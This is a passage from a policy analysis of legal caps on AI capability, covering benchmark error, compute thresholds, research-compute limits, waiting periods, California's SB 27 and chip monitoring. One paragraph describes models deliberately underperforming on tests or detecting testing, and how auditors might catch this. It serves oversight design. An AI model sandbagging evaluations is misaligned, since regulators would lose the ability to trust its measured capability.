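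To reach 95%, the regulator needs the candidate to score about 4.7 points above the reference, and the developer needs it to score about 4.7 points below. Any candidate that scores between 145.3 and 154.7 is therefore legal if the regulator bears the burden of proof and illegal if the developer does. This range spans more than 9 points, or about eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

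The illustrative clause puts the burden of proof on the Office, because a model exceeds the limit only if it scores above X by more than the margin of error. With a 95% margin, a model that is really 4.7 points better than X would pass the test about half the time. Developers would also benefit from imprecise tests, so they would have little reason to help improve them. If a licensing system instead required developers to prove compliance, they would pay for more testing or aim several points below the limit to be safe. That seems better if the purpose is to keep models below X, although it would block some models that are no better than X.

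More precise testing narrows the disputed range. When both models do the same tasks, some errors affect them equally and cancel out. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall from 2.8 to 2, and the probability would rise from 76% to 84%. More questions also help, particularly on a benchmark with a steep slope near X's level. By simple sampling arithmetic, a test like ARC-AGI would need about 170 questions for the expected gap between models at 150 and 152 to reach the 95% mark, and one like WeirdML would need about 890.

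### One score or several

Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, but they did better on different tasks. Artificial Analysis found, on version 4.3 of its index, that Astra completed 41.6% of 657 business workflows without breaking a rule, compared with 32.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did better on long office projects and on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark.

If Fable 5.1 were the reference model, a law could forbid Astra for exceeding it on the composite score, on any one listed domain, or on every listed domain. The table counts each benchmark as a domain and does not account for measurement error. It also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that Astra replaced, for comparison.

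| Legal test | Astra against Fable 5.1 | Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | Legal: 53 to 53 | Illegal: 53 to 47 |
| Any listed domain | Illegal: better at business workflows | Illegal: better at business workflows |
| All listed domains | Legal: worse at scientific programming | Legal: worse on a test of tasks from 44 occupations |

The last row is a strong argument against requiring a model to exceed the reference in every domain. Astra scored 6 points higher overall than its predecessor, and 59% against 40% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of difficult computer tasks. Yet the ban would not have applied to it, because one set of results got worse. A developer could deliberately avoid the ban by neglecting one listed skill.

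A composite test catches that kind of overall improvement, but the general ECI would measure hacking skill poorly. It includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to calculate a separate cyber score.

The illustrative clause would forbid a model that exceeds X "overall or in any scheduled field", which is stricter. It can also make each of two models illegal relative to the other. Astra exceeds Fable 5.1 at business workflows but trails it at scientific programming, so whichever model the legislature chose as the reference, the other would be over the limit.

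Testing many fields also produces false alarms. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as X in ten fields, and in each there is a 5% chance that random error makes it appear to exceed the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Office could lower the error rate in each field from 5% to 0.5%. But with the standard errors in the earlier example, the margin would then grow from 4.7 points to 7.3, and a model could be considerably better than X in a dangerous field before the Office could act. Testing only the composite and a short list of dangerous fields would reduce both problems.

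Small benchmarks also make it harder to show that a model exceeds the reference. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench, but that benchmark has only 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis ran each three times. Even if all 198 attempts counted as independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 5 points, too large for a 7.1-point gap to reach 95% confidence. The gap in completed business workflows, measured on 657 tasks, would easily reach that level.

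The Office could also compare a candidate with X in a single field by using Epoch AI's domain scores for mathematics and software. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 has the maths results expected of a model at 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models generally did better at software and worse at maths than expected from their general scores. The Office could not use the domain scores to judge whether software skills were advancing faster than maths skills, because Epoch AI scales all the domains to rise at the same overall pace.

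A single scale works even less well when the reference is a person. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes estimating four abilities for each test-taker instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. Four scores may describe people and models more accurately, but a law would then need a rule for a model that exceeded people on two of the four.

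### Measuring in hours

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert ten hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

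A legislator can understand a time horizon of ten hours more easily than a score of 150 points, and the time-horizon scale doesn't depend on what score GPT-5 is assigned. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so the 2-point lead in the worked example would correspond to a time horizon about a third longer.

But METR has run short of tasks that are long enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours with that set are unreliable. This method could still test models against a two-hour cap, but probably not against one near the current frontier.

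The results also depend increasingly on how analysts fit the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Suppose a candidate's horizon was first measured at 12 hours and an older reference model's at 10. If a correction took 20% off the candidate's horizon and nothing off the reference's, the candidate would fall to 9.6 hours and become legal, although neither model had changed.

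### Keeping the test usable for years

Benchmarks saturate as models approach full marks, so their scores barely distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC series. With the parameters of the original ARC-AGI, the formula predicts that an improvement from 170 to 175 on the ECI raises a model's score only from 99.4% to 99.8%.

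This matters less for a fixed reference, because the Office only needs to know whether the candidate is above X, not how far above. If X scores 50% on a sound test and the candidate scores 99.9%, the candidate is above X. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive, but only to capabilities near that level. The Office could therefore write hundreds of questions around X's level and use them for years. With a moving reference near the frontier, it would have to keep finding harder questions.

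Leaks are a greater danger to a long-lived test. If its questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model may recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Artificial Analysis (2026) responded in September by doubling the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% of its index, and the next version raised it to 45%. Testers normally worry that companies will use leaked questions to inflate their scores. Under a cap, an accidental leak would harm the developer, because the candidate may have seen answers that appeared online after X finished training, and so score higher than X without being more capable. The Office would need secret questions and would have to keep them off the developer's servers, where employees could copy them.

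An index's scale may also change. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026 but 51 a month later, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. A law that banned models above 60 would have prohibited Opus 5 in August and permitted it in September. A new version can also change the rankings. Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on 4 September but level with it five days later, on the next version.

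Epoch AI recalculates its whole index when new data arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI may also change which two models fix the scale. A statute should therefore name the reference model without stating its score. The Office can then score the reference model and the model being tested on the same version of the index, and the law need only specify which version applies to a model released just before the index changes.

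To retest X on a new version of the test, the Office has to be able to run X. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), some of the others were no longer publicly available, and others needed significant changes to the software that connected them to tools. A deposit of X's weights would solve the first problem but not the second. The Office would also need the code that runs the model, hardware that can still run that code, and someone who understands how these parts work together.

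### Changes after the verdict

A model can also become more capable after the Office has approved it, without any change to its weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how users can make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers, or adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps.

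Repeated attempts alone can greatly raise a model's chance of solving a task. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, and somebody can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 20% chance on each attempt has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten. Artificial Analysis generally scores first attempts, which suits customers who want a quick answer. For a cap on models that could help someone break into computers, the Office should allow many attempts in its tests, because an attacker can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked.

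A candidate that was level with X at approval could later exceed it when both are retested with new tools, because a newer model may gain more than an old one from a long run or a complicated tool. The illustrative clause lets a developer rely on the Office's written finding and sets no expiry date. If findings lapsed after a year, the Office could take account of better tools, but developers would risk losing a product they had already sold. Expiry would achieve little for an open-weight model, because people would keep their copies. The Office would do better to test such a model before release with a much larger budget than most users have, and to require a margin below X.

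A model may also perform worse on the test than in ordinary use, either because its developer trained it to or because it has detected signs of testing. A cap gives developers a reason to want low scores, whereas most benchmarks were designed for companies that wanted high ones. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the relevant tasks, and by having automated auditors search the developer's research for attempts to train the model to underperform. The $1 million of further training in the illustrative clause would allow the first of these checks, but the Office would need access to the candidate's weights or a developer willing to do the training under supervision.

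## Limiting training before a model's capability is known

The Office can only test a model that exists. That is too late for a training cap, because a developer whose model turns out to exceed the reference has already made what the law forbids. The law therefore has to rely on information available earlier. A developer can forecast a model's capability before training starts or test unfinished copies during training. Otherwise, the legislature has to limit a proxy for capability, usually training compute.

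### Forecasting from a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Researchers at DeepMind published one of the best known in 2022. In simplified notation it is:

loss = E + A/N^x + B/T^y

- Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or word fragment. It is the natural logarithm of perplexity.
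- N is the number of weights, also called parameters.
- T is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain however large N and T became.
- A, B, x and y are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly between more weights and more text, the loss falls to about 1.86.

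Training compute is easy to estimate as roughly 6 × N × T, where N is the number of weights and T is the number of training tokens. For each token, a computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Google trained Gemma 3 27B, which has 27 billion weights, on 14 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

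A legislator, however, wants to know whether a model could break into a bank, and can't tell that from a loss of 1.86. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, finds that loss correlates reasonably well but imperfectly with practical abilities. Models had performed disappointingly in many practical applications and had occasionally shown abilities that nobody predicted. He also saw signs in early 2025 that scale was becoming a worse guide to ability. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest big pretraining runs (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), while systems trained to reason at length were improving quickly.

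A forecast based on compute can badly underestimate a model's capability, as happens with DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3, mostly in reasoning. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took about 6% more compute than V3 and scored 6.7 points higher on the capability index. A scaling law fitted to pretraining runs would have predicted almost no difference. The actual gain exceeds the 4.7 points that the regulator needed to prove a breach in the earlier worked example.

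Forecasts for the whole field are easier, because surprises in single models partly average out, but they depend on the trend continuing. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If so, a forecast made that spring from the earlier trend would have been too low. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need contingency plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected.

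A regulator could still use a forecast of a model's capability to decide whether to license a training run, as long as the developer aimed well below the reference model. The forecast would be a poor basis for a prosecution, because two honest experts could easily disagree by more than the disputed gap between the two models.

### Testing unfinished models

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, partly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. The Office could require tests on these copies and order the developer to stop training when one came close to the limit.

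Suppose model X scores 150 and each checkpoint scores about 3 points more than the one before. A developer that wanted to be 95% sure of staying below X until the next test would have to stop training at about 142, allowing 3 points for the expected gain and 4.7 for measurement error. It would give up more than six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Testing more often would reduce the allowance for expected gain but not the allowance for measurement error.

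Checkpoints are also hard to test fairly. One saved halfway through pretraining has not learned to follow instructions or reason at length, so it may fail tasks that the finished model would do easily. The Office would have to give each checkpoint some of the later training before testing it, while the main run paused or continued towards the limit.

The illustrative clause also forbids keeping a model above X, so a developer whose checkpoint passed the limit by accident would commit a second offence by storing it. A workable law would protect a developer that stopped training, told the Office and surrendered the checkpoint.

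### Turning a compute threshold into a ban

Lawmakers favor training compute as a measure because a developer can count it before and during a run. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶, which appeared in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 and is now in SB 53, the California safety law in force since January 2026. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53, would lower that law's threshold to 10²⁵.

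Developers that cross any of these lines take on duties such as reporting or risk assessment. If the EU's line were a ban instead, it would have outlawed GPT-4 and permitted the more capable DeepSeek-R1. That mistake is tolerable when the line only triggers duties, because OpenAI does some extra work on an old model and the Commission can designate R1 as a systemic risk later. A criminal ban could not fairly be extended to R1 afterwards, because DeepSeek would have obeyed the law as it stood when it trained the model.

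Caputo expects the EU's number to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, simply because it gives officials a clear cutoff. A ban would depend on the number even more heavily, and would give developers a much better reason to avoid it. A company that stays below a reporting threshold saves some paperwork. One that reaches frontier capability while staying below a ban gets a product its law-abiding competitors can't match. Ansari lists four ways of doing this, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

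- fine-tuning a smaller model that somebody has already trained
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding an existing model into a larger one
- spending more compute when the model runs.

The count of training compute would also be disputed in court. A rough total is enough for a regulator collecting reports, but a prosecutor would need to know whether the total includes abandoned experiments, the compute another model used to generate training data, and the training of any larger model from which the new one was distilled. The EU Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo doubts that this wording covers reasoning systems unless it is stretched "quite far".

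### How the threshold loosens

Suppose better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year. After t years, a developer can match a run of C FLOP with C/rᵗ FLOP. If r is 3, matching a 10²⁶ FLOP run after two years takes 10²⁶/3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could then build a model as capable as the forbidden ones with about a ninth of the compute the law permits.

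A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance is close to Epoch AI's estimate. In a 2024 study of language models, Epoch AI estimated that this compute halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute that matches a 10²⁶ run after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
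|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (Epoch AI's slow end) | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 2.8-fold (Epoch AI's main estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| 3-fold (round figure) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold (Epoch AI's fast end) | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years |

The true rate in 2026 is probably above 2.8. Epoch AI's study covered models only up to 2023, and Ho and colleagues' 2025 work on the capability index produced higher but broadly consistent estimates. Gemma 3's result against GPT-4, achieved two years later with a ninth of the compute, by itself implies that the compute needed falls threefold each year.

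The rate might be lower under a worldwide cap. Google trained Gemma 3 partly by distillation from a larger model, and the estimate leaves out the compute used for that larger model. If nobody could build larger models, developers would lose this source of low-compute progress, but they would keep it if the cap bound only one country.

An agency could keep the limit on capability roughly constant by dividing the threshold by r every year. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, divided by three every year, would fall to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after five years, less than DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022.

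Compute spent after pretraining also adds capability. The extra training that produced R1 counts as training compute, but time spent running the finished model does not. Ansari found that the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice all leave it out. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might need only 10²⁴ in one with more time to run. A gap of that size would equal about four years of progress at threefold a year. The user pays for the extra running time on every task, so the loophole matters most to people with a few very valuable tasks, including some attackers.

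### Limiting the research instead

No amount of training compute will correspond to a fixed capability for long, and several proposals from 2026 instead limit the work that makes models better. The AI Futures Project's August paper sets out four main options. It responded to the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually received 1,386 signatures.

The simplest limit is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones. A government could order companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave any surplus idle. Companies might still stockpile AI-generated data for later, and their engineers could go on making existing models cheaper to run. But while it lasted, a halt would come close to a fixed capability limit. The main difference is that a halt would keep each company at its own best model, while a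 cap set at the leading company's best model would let the others catch up.

California legislators have proposed a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

The next option would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They could not buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, because a friendly customer could then do their research for them. Since the safety research must be published, auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that hid capability work in its safety share would pay for the computing and give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety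 work to avoid revealing them, so the group suggests starting the safety share at about 5% and raising it once the system works.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, developed this into a direct cap on the share of computing power used for capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", when AI research by AI sharply accelerates progress. In their sample disclosure, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research. Cutting that to 15% would reduce its research compute by a factor of about four, but if its total computing power doubled every year, its research compute would return to its original level in about two years.

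Shares therefore control how quickly models become more capable without capping their capability. A regulator could add a cap by raising the customers' share to 100% as soon as any company's best model became as capable as the reference model.

The third option, the nine-month rule for models used in AI research, is a moving limit. The group projects that it would slow progress less than compute shares would at lower capability levels and more at higher ones, because a delay holds research back more when each new model speeds it up a great deal. For the same reason, people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development should find the rule fairly harmless.

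A footnote describes a stricter version, in which no model above "capability level X" may be used for AI research and X is held constant. Unlike the nine-month rule, this version has a fixed reference, and a legislator could set X at the capability level of a named model. But it restricts only the use of models for AI research, so a company could still train and sell a model far above X if people and weaker models did the research. The group thinks a constant X would be feasible in a single country only if X was fairly high.

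The last option, the maximum risk level, is the least like a capability limit, because a very capable model is lawful if assessors think its developer can control it. The limit of 1% a month comes from a worked example in which regulation reduces the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

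In August the group called this its best guess at the ideal system, given time to prepare. By November its view of the near term had hardened. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a similar idea, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover writes that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies under pressure would probably carry on much as before, but with official approval. He also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A capability cap avoids the first criticism, because no safety argument would exempt a model from it. The second still applies if the reference model is close to the dangerous level and tests are imprecise.

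### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. But it outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The law would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

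Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's approach to pacing, which is to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A developer can lift this capability limit by improving its safeguards, much like under OpenAI's second principle. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects its decisions to be contested judgement calls.

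The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen considerably. During this period, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. The developer could still train the model and sell it immediately. Amodei's wording still requires someone to decide which model the new one is compared with. If it is the developer's previous model, capability could again rise in steps too small to count as "significantly greater".

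Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how both lengths would affect when superintelligence (ASI) arrives.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
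| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait | 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on research compute | 1 year until the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

Both sets of estimates for waiting periods use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence. The explanation is that research continues during a wait with the previous model, which is only slightly behind, and this is plausible. Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might give "an extra year or two", but on these figures a 60-day wait would give about four months. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei's offer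 to slowing a car near the Grand Canyon in thick fog from 90 km/h to 85. The comparison is fair for a 14-day wait, but the agency in Amodei's plan could choose a much longer one.

The first row matters most for a training cap. Delaying a single run hardly delays capability if researchers keep working, because their improvements go into the next run. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates that delay. A compute ban that stopped large runs but not research would have a similar weakness, because the improvements would go into smaller, lawful runs.

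### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta unveiled the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) on 7 December 2026, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The bill, which is not yet law, would cap research compute and impose a waiting period, both starting on 1 April 2027.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the compute cap applies to a "very large frontier developer", one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months. Such a company could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research, including training and experiments. For a set period after it last changed a frontier model's weights, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety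 and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The bill leaves both the percentage and the period blank.

Neither provision limits how capable a model may be. A company could train and sell the most capable model in the world with its permitted share. The bill comes closer to a capability cap by letting California's Office of Emergency Services restrict the rate of progress in other ways from July 2027. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, thinks these could include "absolute limits on capability advancement". If the office set such a limit at the capability of a named model, California would have a capability cap.

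The threshold for a frontier model brings back the erosion problem. Models below 10²⁵ FLOP are exempt from the waiting period, so a company could do its research with a new, efficient model just under the threshold. Lifland and colleagues think such a model could probably already beat the older, larger models the company could still use during a wait of several months. A company might also avoid the compute cap by working on small models. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, but worry that even then the slowdown would come too late. They would like the bill to pass, and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project. They call their hope that it might gain a year or so "quite optimistic".

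Large developers could also get around the limits through outside companies. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any wait, and the work would not count towards the developer's cap. If the developer then obtained the results, it would have outsourced the forbidden research.

The bill measures computing power in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. A company with several kinds of chip could therefore pick the counting method and the allocation that made its research share look smallest. Developers would have to publish their compute allocations from the start, but independent verification would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

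## Detecting a forbidden training run and punishing it

A government that wanted to enforce a training cap from the first day, without SB 27's delay in verification, would need its own evidence to prove that a developer carried out a training run and that the run broke the law. Chips, power lines and invoices help prove that the run happened. They also help prove that it was illegal if the law sets a compute threshold, but if the law forbids models more capable than model X, the Office still needs the weights.

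### What a training run leaves behind

A developer first needs chips, and few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item under nuclear export controls. Sales records therefore show fairly well who bought computing capacity, but they don't show what the buyer did with it, and they miss smuggled chips. Smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million Nvidia H100 chips, the standard unit in this field, into China, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

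One H100 chip draws 700 watts of electricity, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can pick out sites with more than about 10,000 chips by their size, substations and waste heat. This evidence can locate a data centre, but a site training a new model looks much like one running an existing model for customers.

A developer that rents its chips also leaves a contract and a usage record with a cloud provider. These show who had enough computing power for a large run, and when. The provider may not know what the customer computed, and a developer that owns its data centre has no such contract.

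Logs inside the data centre record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. They are the best evidence of a run's size, provided the operator kept them honestly. Training normally needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors can measure network traffic to help tell the two apart.

Only the checkpoints and the finished weights are direct evidence of a model's capability. Testing a copy shows what that copy can do, with the margins of error described earlier, but gives no information about a model the developer didn't hand over.

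Staff can explain what a training run was for. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview a large share of them. But even an honest employee may know only one part of a project, and inspectors will learn less from interviews as AI does more of the research.

The time inspectors have depends on the size of the cluster (a group of connected chips). The table assumes chips running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. The figures for 10²⁴ FLOP and the registration dates come from Scher and colleagues, and the GPT-4 figures are based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute.

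| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match GPT-4's training compute | Expected registration after a treaty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2.5 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 25 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 8 months | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 6.7 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 42 years | Year 2 |

The largest clusters are the easiest to find, but they also finish training runs the fastest. An inspector who visited the largest site once a month could miss a dozen runs the size of GPT-4's, so large sites need continuous records or resident inspectors. Runs at small sites take longer, which gives inspectors plenty of time to catch them, but inspectors may not know that the sites exist.

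### Registers, cloud reports and compute accounts

A register of large clusters is the simplest design. Owners tell the regulator where their chips are, how many they have and how they are connected. When Belfield wrote in 2024, US companies had to notify the government of large data centres, frontier training runs and large foreign jobs on American-owned clouds. Those duties came largely from Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. Belfield proposed further steps, including regular usage reports, data-centre audits and approval before training.

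Reports by cloud providers would work like the checks banks make on their customers. The US Commerce Department has proposed that providers verify the identity of foreign users, under a separate 2021 order. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further, by requiring anyone who wants more than a set amount of computing power to prove their identity and describe the project. Providers would have to refuse unverified customers and report suspicious ones. The paper cites the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks.

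Auditors could then compare a company's declared work with what its chips could have done. At the speed assumed above, 20,000 H100s can perform about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the declared jobs and idle time account for less than that, the auditor asks about the difference. The lower the legal limit, the more accurate the accounts must be. A run the size of GPT-4's would use 41% of the month's capacity, which even poor accounts would reveal. An auditor could easily mistake a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would use only 2%, for faulty chips or rounding.

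Belfield describes a less intrusive check, based on work by Shavit. The auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that returns the solution late may be busy with an undeclared job. This protects the company's secrets because the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. Finding out what the chip was doing still requires an inspection.

### Monitoring built into the chips

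Chips could also enforce a limit themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare several designs. Their estimates of development time come mostly from research published in 2024.

| Design | What it would do | Resistance to tampering | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Stop or slow a chip after a set number of operations until an authority renews its licence | Low, if done in the chip's built-in software | Within a year |
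| Fixed sets | Limit how many chips can work together | Medium | Less than a year |
| Model locking | Encrypt the weights so that only authorised chips can run them | High, with secure hardware | 1 to 5 years |
| Compute caps | Count all the operations behind a model in a sealed processor and halt at the limit | High | Several years |

The designs that could arrive soonest are the easiest to defeat. Fixed sets, which restrict data transfer between groups of chips, have also lost some of their value because researchers at DeepMind showed that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the data transfer it used to need. In 2026, Barnett's *The Closing Window* still described chip monitoring as early work that had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, so a legislator should treat all of this as a proposal.

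Model locking would suit a release cap, because outsiders could not run a model until the regulator supplied a key. It would not stop the developer from training, testing or using the model internally. None of the four designs measures capability. A chip can count operations, but that count doesn't show whether the resulting model is better than GPT-4.

### The strictest schemes

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty, which no government has adopted, puts the United States and China in charge of a worldwide coalition. Its main limits are:

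- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs advance approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

The first limit is about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute and less than half of what Google used for Gemma 3 27B. The limit on further training would cover runs that SB 1047's fine-tuning rule would have missed. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to turn V3 into R1, twice what the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limits.

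The developer of an approved run would have to show the coalition's technical staff all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began, and they could approve only techniques on an official list. The technical staff could demand checkpoints and order a pause. Countries would register their clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If someone produced credible evidence of a secret site, the United States and China could jointly order an inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

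Much of this has precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. But the 16-chip threshold looks too ambitious for the timetable. The treaty text allows 120 days to register every cluster above it, while the group's schedule doesn't have the smallest ones registered until the second year.

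The size limit for unmonitored clusters would also have to fall over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to fewer than two after two years to give the same assurance. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly fall as high as sixtyfold. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They call this ban controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no way to make the compute limits last without it.

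The "pause button" paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues is less specific. It proposes a global halt above some compute threshold, enforced through chip licences, a worldwide register and production quotas. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible ceiling for training and 10²⁰ operations per second as the cluster size that would trigger scrutiny. A cluster of that size would have about 100,000 H100s running at full speed, more than 6,000 times the treaty's threshold. A regulator could find every such site within days, but would miss a 10,000-chip cluster that could match GPT-4's training compute in under a month.

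*The Closing Window* builds on the draft treaty and examines what could later make such a regime impossible. Barnett helped write the treaty, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier work at the same institute. The three schemes therefore amount to one line of thought, so their agreement that the approach is feasible is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

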